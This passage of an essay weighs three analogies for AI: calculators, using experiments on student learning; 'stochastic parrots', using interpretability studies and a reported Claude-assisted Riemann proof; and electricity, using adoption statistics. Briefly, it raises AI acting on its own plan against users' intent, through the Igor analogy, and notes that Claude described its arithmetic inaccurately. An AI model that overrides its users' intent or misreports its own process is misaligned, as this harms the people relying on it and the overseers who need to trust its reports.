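*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Turkey that tested whether this matters. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

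During practice with AI, the group using GPT Base, the unrestricted version, solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

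This pattern differs from the one in the calculator studies. Hembree's review covered research from the calculator's first years in schools, and most of its results were already positive. So the difference probably isn't explained by teachers having had decades to get used to calculators but less than a year to get used to ChatGPT.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In one, described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) by Liu and colleagues, 104 people had an assistant running GPT-5 for five reading-comprehension problems and then lost it for the last three, while 97 people did all eight alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in this experiment and two with mathematics, people did better while they had the AI, then did worse and gave up more readily once it was gone. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted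 Verification* (2026), Shen and Tamkin similarly found that programmers who had access to AI while learning an unfamiliar software library had mastered less of it when tested.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had studied without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

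The immediate gain may be overstated, because the students allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect roughly in half, from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so its smaller and less certain result is probably less distorted.

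How students used the AI seems to matter a lot. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the AI users had it explain things or otherwise work with them, while 9% had it do the work for them. Essays from that 9% were rated far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote another essay unaided. That group probably had fewer than ten students, and because students chose how to use the AI, those who delegated may have been weaker or less motivated to begin with.

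Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes identified six, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, the students whom researchers steered towards doing their own thinking scored higher on later tests. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in their questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

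Other studies point to gains, or at least no harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the improvement people made on a task with AI carried over to follow-up questions without it. But those questions came immediately and concerned the same task, so the study does not call the improvement learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations on average. That average can hide large differences, because it combines tutors designed to withhold answers with chatbots that give them freely.

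Classroom experiments may also miss what students do at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used records of millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so it inferred the effect by comparing problems AI could easily solve with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. FutureEd notes that the study is a working paper and has not yet been peer reviewed.

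This evidence supports Altman's advice more than his reassurance. Schools probably should adapt, and the more successful experiments suggest how, by having the AI explain or give hints while the student does the work. But the fact that calculators did little harm is weak evidence that an unrestricted chatbot will do little harm. School computers and internet access resemble ChatGPT at least as closely as calculators do, and comparing it to them would have been much less reassuring. Contractor and Reyes note that simply providing more computers and internet access has not consistently improved achievement.

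### "It's just a tool"

The panel presenter relies on the comparison more than Altman does, using it as evidence. The presenter's argument is that if generative AI is like a calculator, and nobody makes a fuss about calculators, then nobody should make a fuss about generative AI. Romero (2023), in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*, complained that people who use the analogy pick out the similarities that make ChatGPT look useful and ignore the differences that make it look worse.

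Rodriguez Louro lists five of those differences:

1. Calculators don't hallucinate or persuade. Someone who enters 888 ÷ 8 gets 111, whereas chatbots have fabricated legal cases.
2. Making calculators didn't raise the same ethical problems. Workers in Kenya sifted through traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour to help make ChatGPT, and data centres compete with people for water.
3. Calculators don't undermine autonomy. They never offered to decide what someone should eat or when to kiss a date.
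4. Calculators have no social or linguistic bias, while chatbots handle mainstream English well and often reword or mislabel other varieties.
5. Calculators do one kind of job. A chatbot may act as an editor, a therapist or a boyfriend, sometimes in one sitting.

The objections about persuasion and range weaken the calculator analogy most. A calculator is harmless because it does one narrow job and cannot persuade anyone. Labour conditions and water use are good reasons to worry about AI, but they have little bearing on whether people could lose control of it. Autonomy separates AI from calculators less than Rodriguez Louro suggests. Critics made a similar charge against calculators, and the Hechinger Report quotes a 2005 report complaining that they let students "arrive at answers without thinking". The learning experiments suggest that this criticism applies more strongly to chatbots, at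 least when students ask them for answers.

Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, agrees that the analogy can hide troubling features of AI but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it. Writing in ScienceAlert, he argues that language models really are word calculators. English speakers say "salt and pepper" and "strong tea" rather than "pepper and salt" or "powerful tea" because they pick up on which words usually go together. Language models calculate these patterns on an enormous scale. Milak adds that they do so without understanding the words, though whether they understand is a separate dispute.

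He is right that the models calculate, but that doesn't make the presenter's argument sound. When a calculator divides 888 by 8, the result is the answer to the question, whereas a language model calculates which words are likely to come next to produce a plausible sentence that may be false. Calculating also doesn't make a machine weak or harmless. Chess programs only calculate, and the best of them beat every human player.

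As an alternative to the calculator, Alexander suggests that generative AI might be like Igor, the mad scientist's assistant, who usually obeys but sometimes gets creative or follows a plan of his own. In the 1935 film *Bride of Frankenstein*, two scientists complain about the quality of the hearts in their cadavers, and an assistant murders a passer-by to get them a fresh one. Like a calculator, he does jobs that other people give him. Anyone who picks the calculator over Igor is assuming that AI will do only what its users meant, which people who worry about control doubt.

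## Is a language model a "stochastic parrot"?

When Eldin Milak defended the calculator comparison, he added that language models work out which words go together without understanding any of them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made the same claim in 2021. The linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote it with the leaders of Google's AI ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). According to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender, Google's alarm at the paper reportedly led it to fire Gebru and Mitchell, and the American Dialect Society later made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

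People now use "stochastic parrot" to say that a fluent machine needn't understand anything, that it can only rearrange what it has read, or that nobody needs to fear it. The first claim doesn't imply either of the others.

### The definition and the octopus

Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Bender explained in the interview that the element of chance means the model doesn't repeat its data verbatim. The definition therefore allows for sentences that nobody has written before.

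The argument behind it comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things that speakers might intend to communicate, then meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression with an intention that it can convey:

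M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an expression (e) means working out what the speaker intends to communicate (i). Listeners do this partly by knowing what the words conventionally mean and partly by guessing what the speaker has in mind. Someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who recently came back from China.

Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from text alone has too little information to work out what people use words to communicate, however much text it gets, because text contains only the words themselves. They compare it to a person who speaks no Chinese trying to learn the language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

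Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

While A only makes small talk, the octopus does well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, assuming the reply came from someone who understood the instructions. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller tried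 a similar plea on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus example is vivid, but it is persuasive partly because the octopus has overheard so little. It knows only the daily chatter of two people, whereas a modern language model's training text includes a great deal about bears, ropes and improvised weapons. An octopus that had intercepted a whole library might have sent A some good advice. Bender and Koller could reply that it still couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. That may be so, but the advice could have saved A from the bear anyway.

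The 2021 paper argues that the coherence of a language model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". People use language to share thoughts, and as they read they automatically form a picture of the writer, including what the writer believes and wants, even when they know nothing about the writer. They do the same with text from a language model, although its training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. Bender and colleagues conclude that the reader's sense of understanding an implicit meaning is an illusion.

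### What the authors say the phrase is for

In the October 2024 interview, Bender said the metaphor was meant "to make vivid" that language models produce only the form of language. She also recalled that the team had felt on thin ice when they wrote that part of the paper. In late 2020, people mostly used language models as components of other systems. A transcription program, for example, might use one to choose between two phrases that sound alike, but the information still came from the speaker. Bender and her co-authors correctly warned that once people used the models to generate text, readers would think it came from someone who was accountable for it.

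Mitchell returned to the phrase in March 2026 in a Medium post called *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. She wrote that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that language models are intelligent, which she called "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". She distinguished language models from the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and said the phrase doesn't apply to those systems. In May 2026 Bender said her criticism wasn't aimed at the models.

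Read this way, the phrase is a warning against concluding that a machine is intelligent because it writes well. It doesn't imply that the machine is unintelligent, let alone that there are things it will never be able to do. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives us no reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees, but the room may still be at that temperature.

The earlier work and the interview went further than this, making claims about performance that people can check. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it couldn't connect its words to the world. They even thought a pure language model couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals". In the interview, Bender said that when a model's output happens to be true or useful, "that's by chance".

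People who take the phrase as a forecast of what AI will never do have some basis for that reading. The claim Bender and Koller made in 2020 was stronger and harder to defend than the one in the 2026 clarifications.

### Do models only recombine their training text?

The popular version of the parrot comparison, that language models only recombine their training text, is too vague to test. Bender herself rejects the idea that models normally copy passages word for word, and nearly all human writers also produce new arrangements of old words. The more interesting version is that models work with surface patterns, hold nothing inside that corresponds to what the text is about, and therefore fail on problems that don't resemble their training text.

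Bender and Koller had good evidence for this when they wrote. They cite a 2019 experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had done remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao suspected that certain words gave the answers away. When they added negated versions of the examples so that those words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

GPT-3's arithmetic is evidence against the parrot comparison. OpenAI trained the model, which it described in 2020, only to predict text. Given a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 made plenty of mistakes, but neither memorization nor chance can explain most of its correct answers.

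One experiment on what goes on inside these models used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves from about 20 million games, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. It still hardly ever made an illegal move.

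To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues next trained a second, much smaller network to guess the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. It was right about 98% of the time. They then tested whether the first network used this information by altering its internal activity to match a different position, for instance by flipping a disc from black to white. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Although the network had received only strings of symbols, it had built something that worked like a board.

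Othello is a small game with exact rules, and the list of moves determines the position. This result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on human writing represents bears or coconuts equally well. But it does disprove the general claim that a system trained to predict sequences can't form a model of whatever produced them.

Researchers have since found similar structures in commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", as a model that had only memorised the association might have, but they also found an intermediate step, a pattern of activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model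 was completing a rhyming couplet, patterns for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations, one that roughly estimated the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The explanation looks a lot like parroting, since countless texts explain addition that way, but the addition doesn't. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

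The internal picture can also be badly wrong even when a model performs well. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on the turns of taxi journeys in New York City. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist, some running over the top of others. When they closed 1% of the streets, so that the network had to find detours, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

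These experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model and the task. Some of what models do is surface pattern matching, which fails when circumstances change. In other cases, researchers have found internal structure that tracks the subject matter, and changing that structure changed the output. So "it only recombines text" is a reasonable first guess about why a model failed at a particular task, but a poor general theory of how language models work.

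### The Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved mathematical problems also test the hypothesis, because the training text contains no solution to copy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, have a real part of one-half. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

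The first press reports treated the claim with caution. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) stressed that nobody had independently verified it, and that the existence of computer files didn't show that they proved the right thing. This worry was sensible, because Alpöge had released only a short note with the proof, which was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step.

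The worry didn't last long. In Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
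2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Volunteers isolated Mathlib's version in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem that Alpöge had proved.
4. Each step of the proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

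Someone could also cheat in Lean by adding a new axiom that assumes the conclusion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran all 175,187 modules of the proof through Lean's core checker, which rejected none of them. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help run his checks, but the verdict came from the checking programs, not from Claude, and other people obtained the same result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

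The proof's correctness is therefore about as secure as anyone could ask. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, which the joint statement doesn't mention. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it wins the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the rules also require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

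It is harder to establish how much of the proof was Claude's. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and credited it with at least one idea, about how long to make a chain of theta lifts (a way of transferring certain functions from one mathematical setting to another). He also admitted to a limited command of some of the mathematics. Nobody outside the project has checked his account. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the account the week the company went public. But mathematicians don't usually give away credit for the most famous problem in their subject. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "super excited" by the result, but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

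In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, but this is weaker evidence of novelty. Many people find the result credible, but it has no formal recognition yet. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. Some people also accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right about the route, the solution could be correct and still owe its central ideas to people.

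A defender of the stochastic parrot hypothesis could also call the Riemann proof recombination, since Claude learned its techniques from human mathematicians and may have combined them in a new way. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's on the zeta function as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. But human mathematicians also learn techniques from others and combine them. If recombining existing ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then calling a model's work recombination is no longer a reason to expect it to be weak.

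### Performance and meaning

The best reply for Bender's side is that none of this performance settles whether a model understands anything. Bender and Koller draw on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese uses rule books to look up the symbols that come in and choose which symbols to send out. To people outside, the answers look like those of a fluent speaker, although the person inside understands none of them. Bender and Koller also recall ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s that people became attached to even though they knew it was a program.

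The Lean check gives some support to Bender and Koller's argument. Lean verifies a proof by applying formal rules to strings of symbols, and it would work just as well if nobody knew what the symbols stood for. But someone had to judge whether Mathlib's string of symbols expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts did that. In Bender and Koller's terms, Claude and the checking programs could have handled the form while people supplied the meaning.

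*In defense of stochastic parrots* also argues that the phrase is a useful description of how language models work. Defenders of the phrase can accept that the models can do a great deal.

Critics have two replies. The first is that part of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and a system can learn those relations from text. Someone blind from birth can learn that red is more like orange than like blue, and most people know about neutron stars only from what they have read or heard. Defenders of the octopus argument will answer that the blind person has touched and heard many other things and understands the new words through them. Even so, a blind person is about as good an analogy for a language model as the octopus is, and suggests a less pessimistic conclusion about what a model can learn from text.

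The other reply is that models now learn from more than text. Bender and Koller's argument is about language models, which they define as systems that learn only by predicting strings of text. Developers now also train models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on whether the models' code passes its tests. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a computer program to be the relation between its inputs and its outputs, and imagine a model that sees a vast amount of code but never sees a program run. Today's models get feedback from running programs. Whether this is enough for understanding is debatable, but the original argument doesn't rule it out.

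A benchmark probably won't settle the matter for philosophers who ask whether understanding requires something more, such as intentions or being answerable for what one says. Robert Farrow, a philosopher who took part in the interview, mentioned a former professor who had joked that he too thinks one word after the next. Bender replied that people always experience form and meaning together, while a language model has only form.

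This defence makes the parrot argument less reassuring, because the more impressive the performance the argument allows for, the less it can predict about a system's abilities. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding anything, then we can infer very little about what a system can do from its lack of understanding.

### Harm without understanding

Parrots are harmless because they are small and hardly anyone acts on what they say, not because they don't understand it. Some people argue that a language model can't be dangerous because it is only a "stochastic parrot", but as evidence for that claim, the comparison fails the relevance test.

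Real parrots also understand more than the comparison assumes. The American scientist Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with an African grey parrot called Alex. She taught him to name objects, colours, shapes and small numbers, often by giving him an object when he named it correctly. When she asked him what was the same or different about two objects, he named the right category, such as colour or shape, about four times out of five, including for objects he had never seen before. His training linked words to things he could see and hold, a link that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked, though some psychologists suspected that his answers were only elaborate conditioning. Bender accepts that real parrots are a problem for the metaphor. She said in the interview that it would be better to base it on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, because actual parrots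 "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind".

Even if Alex understood more than other parrots, he was no more dangerous. The danger depends on what a parrot's words can cause. In 2018, British newspapers reported that another African grey, Rocco, had learned to address his keeper's Amazon smart speaker and had tried to order ice cream and watermelon. The keeper should put a lock on purchases whether or not Rocco wanted ice cream. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, now that companies give them access to email, code and payment accounts.

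Most of the harms that Bender and colleagues described in 2021 depend on the system *not* understanding what it writes. A model trained on biased text may reproduce the bias, for example by calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", and people may spread it. Readers may trust fluent text too much because they assume that someone vouches for it. Criminals and extremists can exploit that fluency. The paper reproduces an example in which researchers studying extremism gave GPT-3 a few questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, and the model continued with a long, detailed biography of the group's leader.

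An AI system that threatened human survival would need to choose effective actions, but it wouldn't need to understand language in Bender and Koller's sense, any more than a chess program does. Acting effectively across the whole world, unlike playing chess, may require real understanding, but a skeptic who argues this would need to show that AI systems lack the kind of understanding required. The octopus argument is about whether they grasp what speakers intend, and the mathematical results make it risky to assume that a system without that grasp will also be incompetent.

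The selection test gives the same result. A flu virus copies itself with random errors and understands nothing, so in those respects it resembles a "stochastic parrot" at least as closely as a bird does. Flu kills hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year. The virus is therefore a counterexample to the rule that things without understanding can't do serious harm. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since a language model doesn't infect people or spread between them.

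The parrot comparison does give people a good reason to be careful about alarming things chatbots write about themselves. When a chatbot writes that it longs to be free, readers may imagine a prisoner, but the model may have learned to write such sentences from the many science-fiction stories that contain similar ones. The same caution applies when a chatbot writes that it would never hurt anyone.

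## Does the history of electricity show how fast AI will change society?

People who compare AI to electricity are asking what the world will do with AI and how soon, so they don't need to settle whether a language model understands anything. Andrew Ng's slogan invokes the scale of electricity's effects but not how long they took. Electric motors were driving factory machinery by the early 1880s, but thirty years later most of the power in American factories still came from other sources. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, partly because earlier technologies spread slowly.

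### Why factories took forty years

Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and about two years later the first electric motors were at work in manufacturing, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economist Paul David (1990), is the best-known account of what happened next. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electrification took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. David remarked that someone in 1900 might have seen dynamos, which generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting a line Robert Solow wrote about computers in 1987.

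Devine (1983) calculated that steam engines provided about 80% of factories' drive capacity around 1900 and electric motors about 78% in 1929. He called this perhaps the most rapid and complete switch from one energy source to another, so forty-five years can count as slow or fast depending on the comparison.

Productivity also rose late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, tracked total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over a decade, 1% annual growth lets a factory get about 10% more out of the same workers and equipment, while 5% lets it get over 60% more. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups in the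 1920s, so the cause had to be something that most factories shared.

The way steam factories worked explains much of the delay. One large engine turned a steel shaft that ran along the building and powered the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, and a change in one department could mean shutting down the whole plant. When owners bought electric motors, they often just added them to this arrangement. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting for a set of related machines, so the building and the order of work changed little.

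The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Wires can go almost anywhere, so managers could arrange machines on a single floor in the order the work required and move materials through without doubling back. They could put up lighter buildings, because the walls no longer had to hold heavy overhead shafts. But these changes required a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked.

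Factories took forty years to make full use of electricity, and not only because their owners were slow to grasp what it was for. Electricity was expensive until large regional power stations brought its price down, mainly after 1914. Hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, partly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers therefore had a new reason to get more out of each worker just as power became cheap and money for new plants became available. David and Wright think the productivity surge of the 1920s came from these things happening together.

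The timetable also varied between countries. Britain had a patchwork of small electricity suppliers until Parliament set up a central board in 1926, which built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the decade British factories were about as electrified as American ones. A country that starts late can copy a finished design and avoid earlier mistakes. But rapid adoption didn't guarantee large gains. British productivity grew much more slowly than American productivity had in the 1920s, which David and Wright attribute partly to differences in management and schooling.

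### Four stages, each with its own brake

Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that AI is like a dynamo in any physical respect. What they carry over is a process. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both of those from the adoption of the products. In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also distinguish people learning to use a product from organisations and laws changing around it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk give an example and some speed limits for each stage. The history of electricity has a rough counterpart for every one of them:

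| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo and the electric motor | Large language models | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | Motors that a factory could buy | An AI code editor | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Group drive | People making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn, and worries about safety |
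| Adaptation | Unit drive in new, single-storey factories | Software tailored closely to each person | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The obstacles that slow AI's spread are separate, so removing one doesn't remove the others. A company may build a model that can draft contracts and then spend a long time making it dependable enough to sell. A law firm that buys the product still has to decide who checks the drafts and who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

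Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so people must first put it to work. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because developers needed experience on real roads to make them safe, but nobody wanted to put unsafe cars on the road to get that experience.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. When many readers warmed to their essay after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they told those readers they might have misunderstood it. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not contradict their timetable, since a model can prove theorems in 2026 while hospitals still order their forms as they did in 2016.

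Other general-purpose technologies fit the pattern. IMF (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. Owners had to bring workers into factories to use steam, rebuild production lines to use electricity, and reorganise offices to use computers. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, expect something similar with AI. They think firms have more trouble fitting AI into their operations than getting access to it, and that the work of adapting may use up part of the gains at first. Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that firms pay to help with this work, which is a reason for some caution about how large he says the problem is.

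### How fast is AI spreading in 2026?

If the factors that slowed electrification also apply to AI, we would expect firms to try AI quickly but reorganise around it slowly. Researchers can check this with surveys, though the questions differ and the headline figures are far apart.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used an AI model to help chart the results up to the 22 October release. Averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. In September 2025 the figures ranged from 7% to 13% across firm sizes, but the bureau was then asking only about AI used in producing goods or services. Since November 2025 it has asked about AI used in any business function. Some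 of the increase comes from this wider question, so comparing figures from before and after the change doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

The fullest evidence on how deeply firms use AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of the firms. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year, far below productivity growth in American factories in the 1920s.

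Small businesses report more enthusiasm for AI, but a similar gap between using it and integrating it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small-business owners. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in August 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 63% of AI users used it daily and 18% used agents. People who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners, so the 15% may be too high for small businesses in general.

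The evidence on AI's financial effect is mixed. In a survey of small firms in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% called the effect completely or mostly positive, 27% had seen none so far and 7.5% called it mostly or completely negative. Firms that used AI often were also much more likely to have growing revenue, though growing firms may simply have more money for new software and more interest in it. The owners were also judging their own decisions, and people tend to judge those favorably.

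Some of the same surveys can be used to argue that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, found that 66% of small businesses used AI in 2026, up from 23% in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens thinks the normal-technology essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That could explain the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI is spreading.

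Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment differs from diffusion. A company deploys a capability by making it available, which takes a moment when the product is a website. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They point out that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They add that a majority of American doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

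Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a good one, but their example of thinking models doesn't fit their argument well. They add that GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of such models because it chose automatically when to think. Low use was therefore partly due to a badly designed menu, not only to slow-changing habits, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with a single release. Some obstacles to adoption will be this easy to remove and others will last, like the reluctance to tear down old factories, but usage surveys don't distinguish between them.

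AI may also be spreading faster than electricity did. David's 5% was a share of all the power that drove machinery, whereas most of the AI figures count any firm that uses it at all. A factory with one electric motor and forty steam-driven looms would count as a user, so electricity's spread would look much faster if historians had measured it the same way. The closest equivalent in the AI surveys is probably the executives' hour and a half of use a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week. Electric motors took about sixteen years to reach just under 5%, while AI reached a roughly similar level a little over three years after ChatGPT's release.

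That comparison is crude. Executives aren't typical workers, and time spent using a chatbot doesn't measure how much work it does. Counting from a date before ChatGPT's release would also make AI's spread look slower. But the comparison shows that AI can be spreading shallowly and still be spreading faster than electricity did, and that electricity's slow rise from 5% to 50% doesn't determine how long AI will take to cover the same range.

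### What the dynamo's historians would not predict

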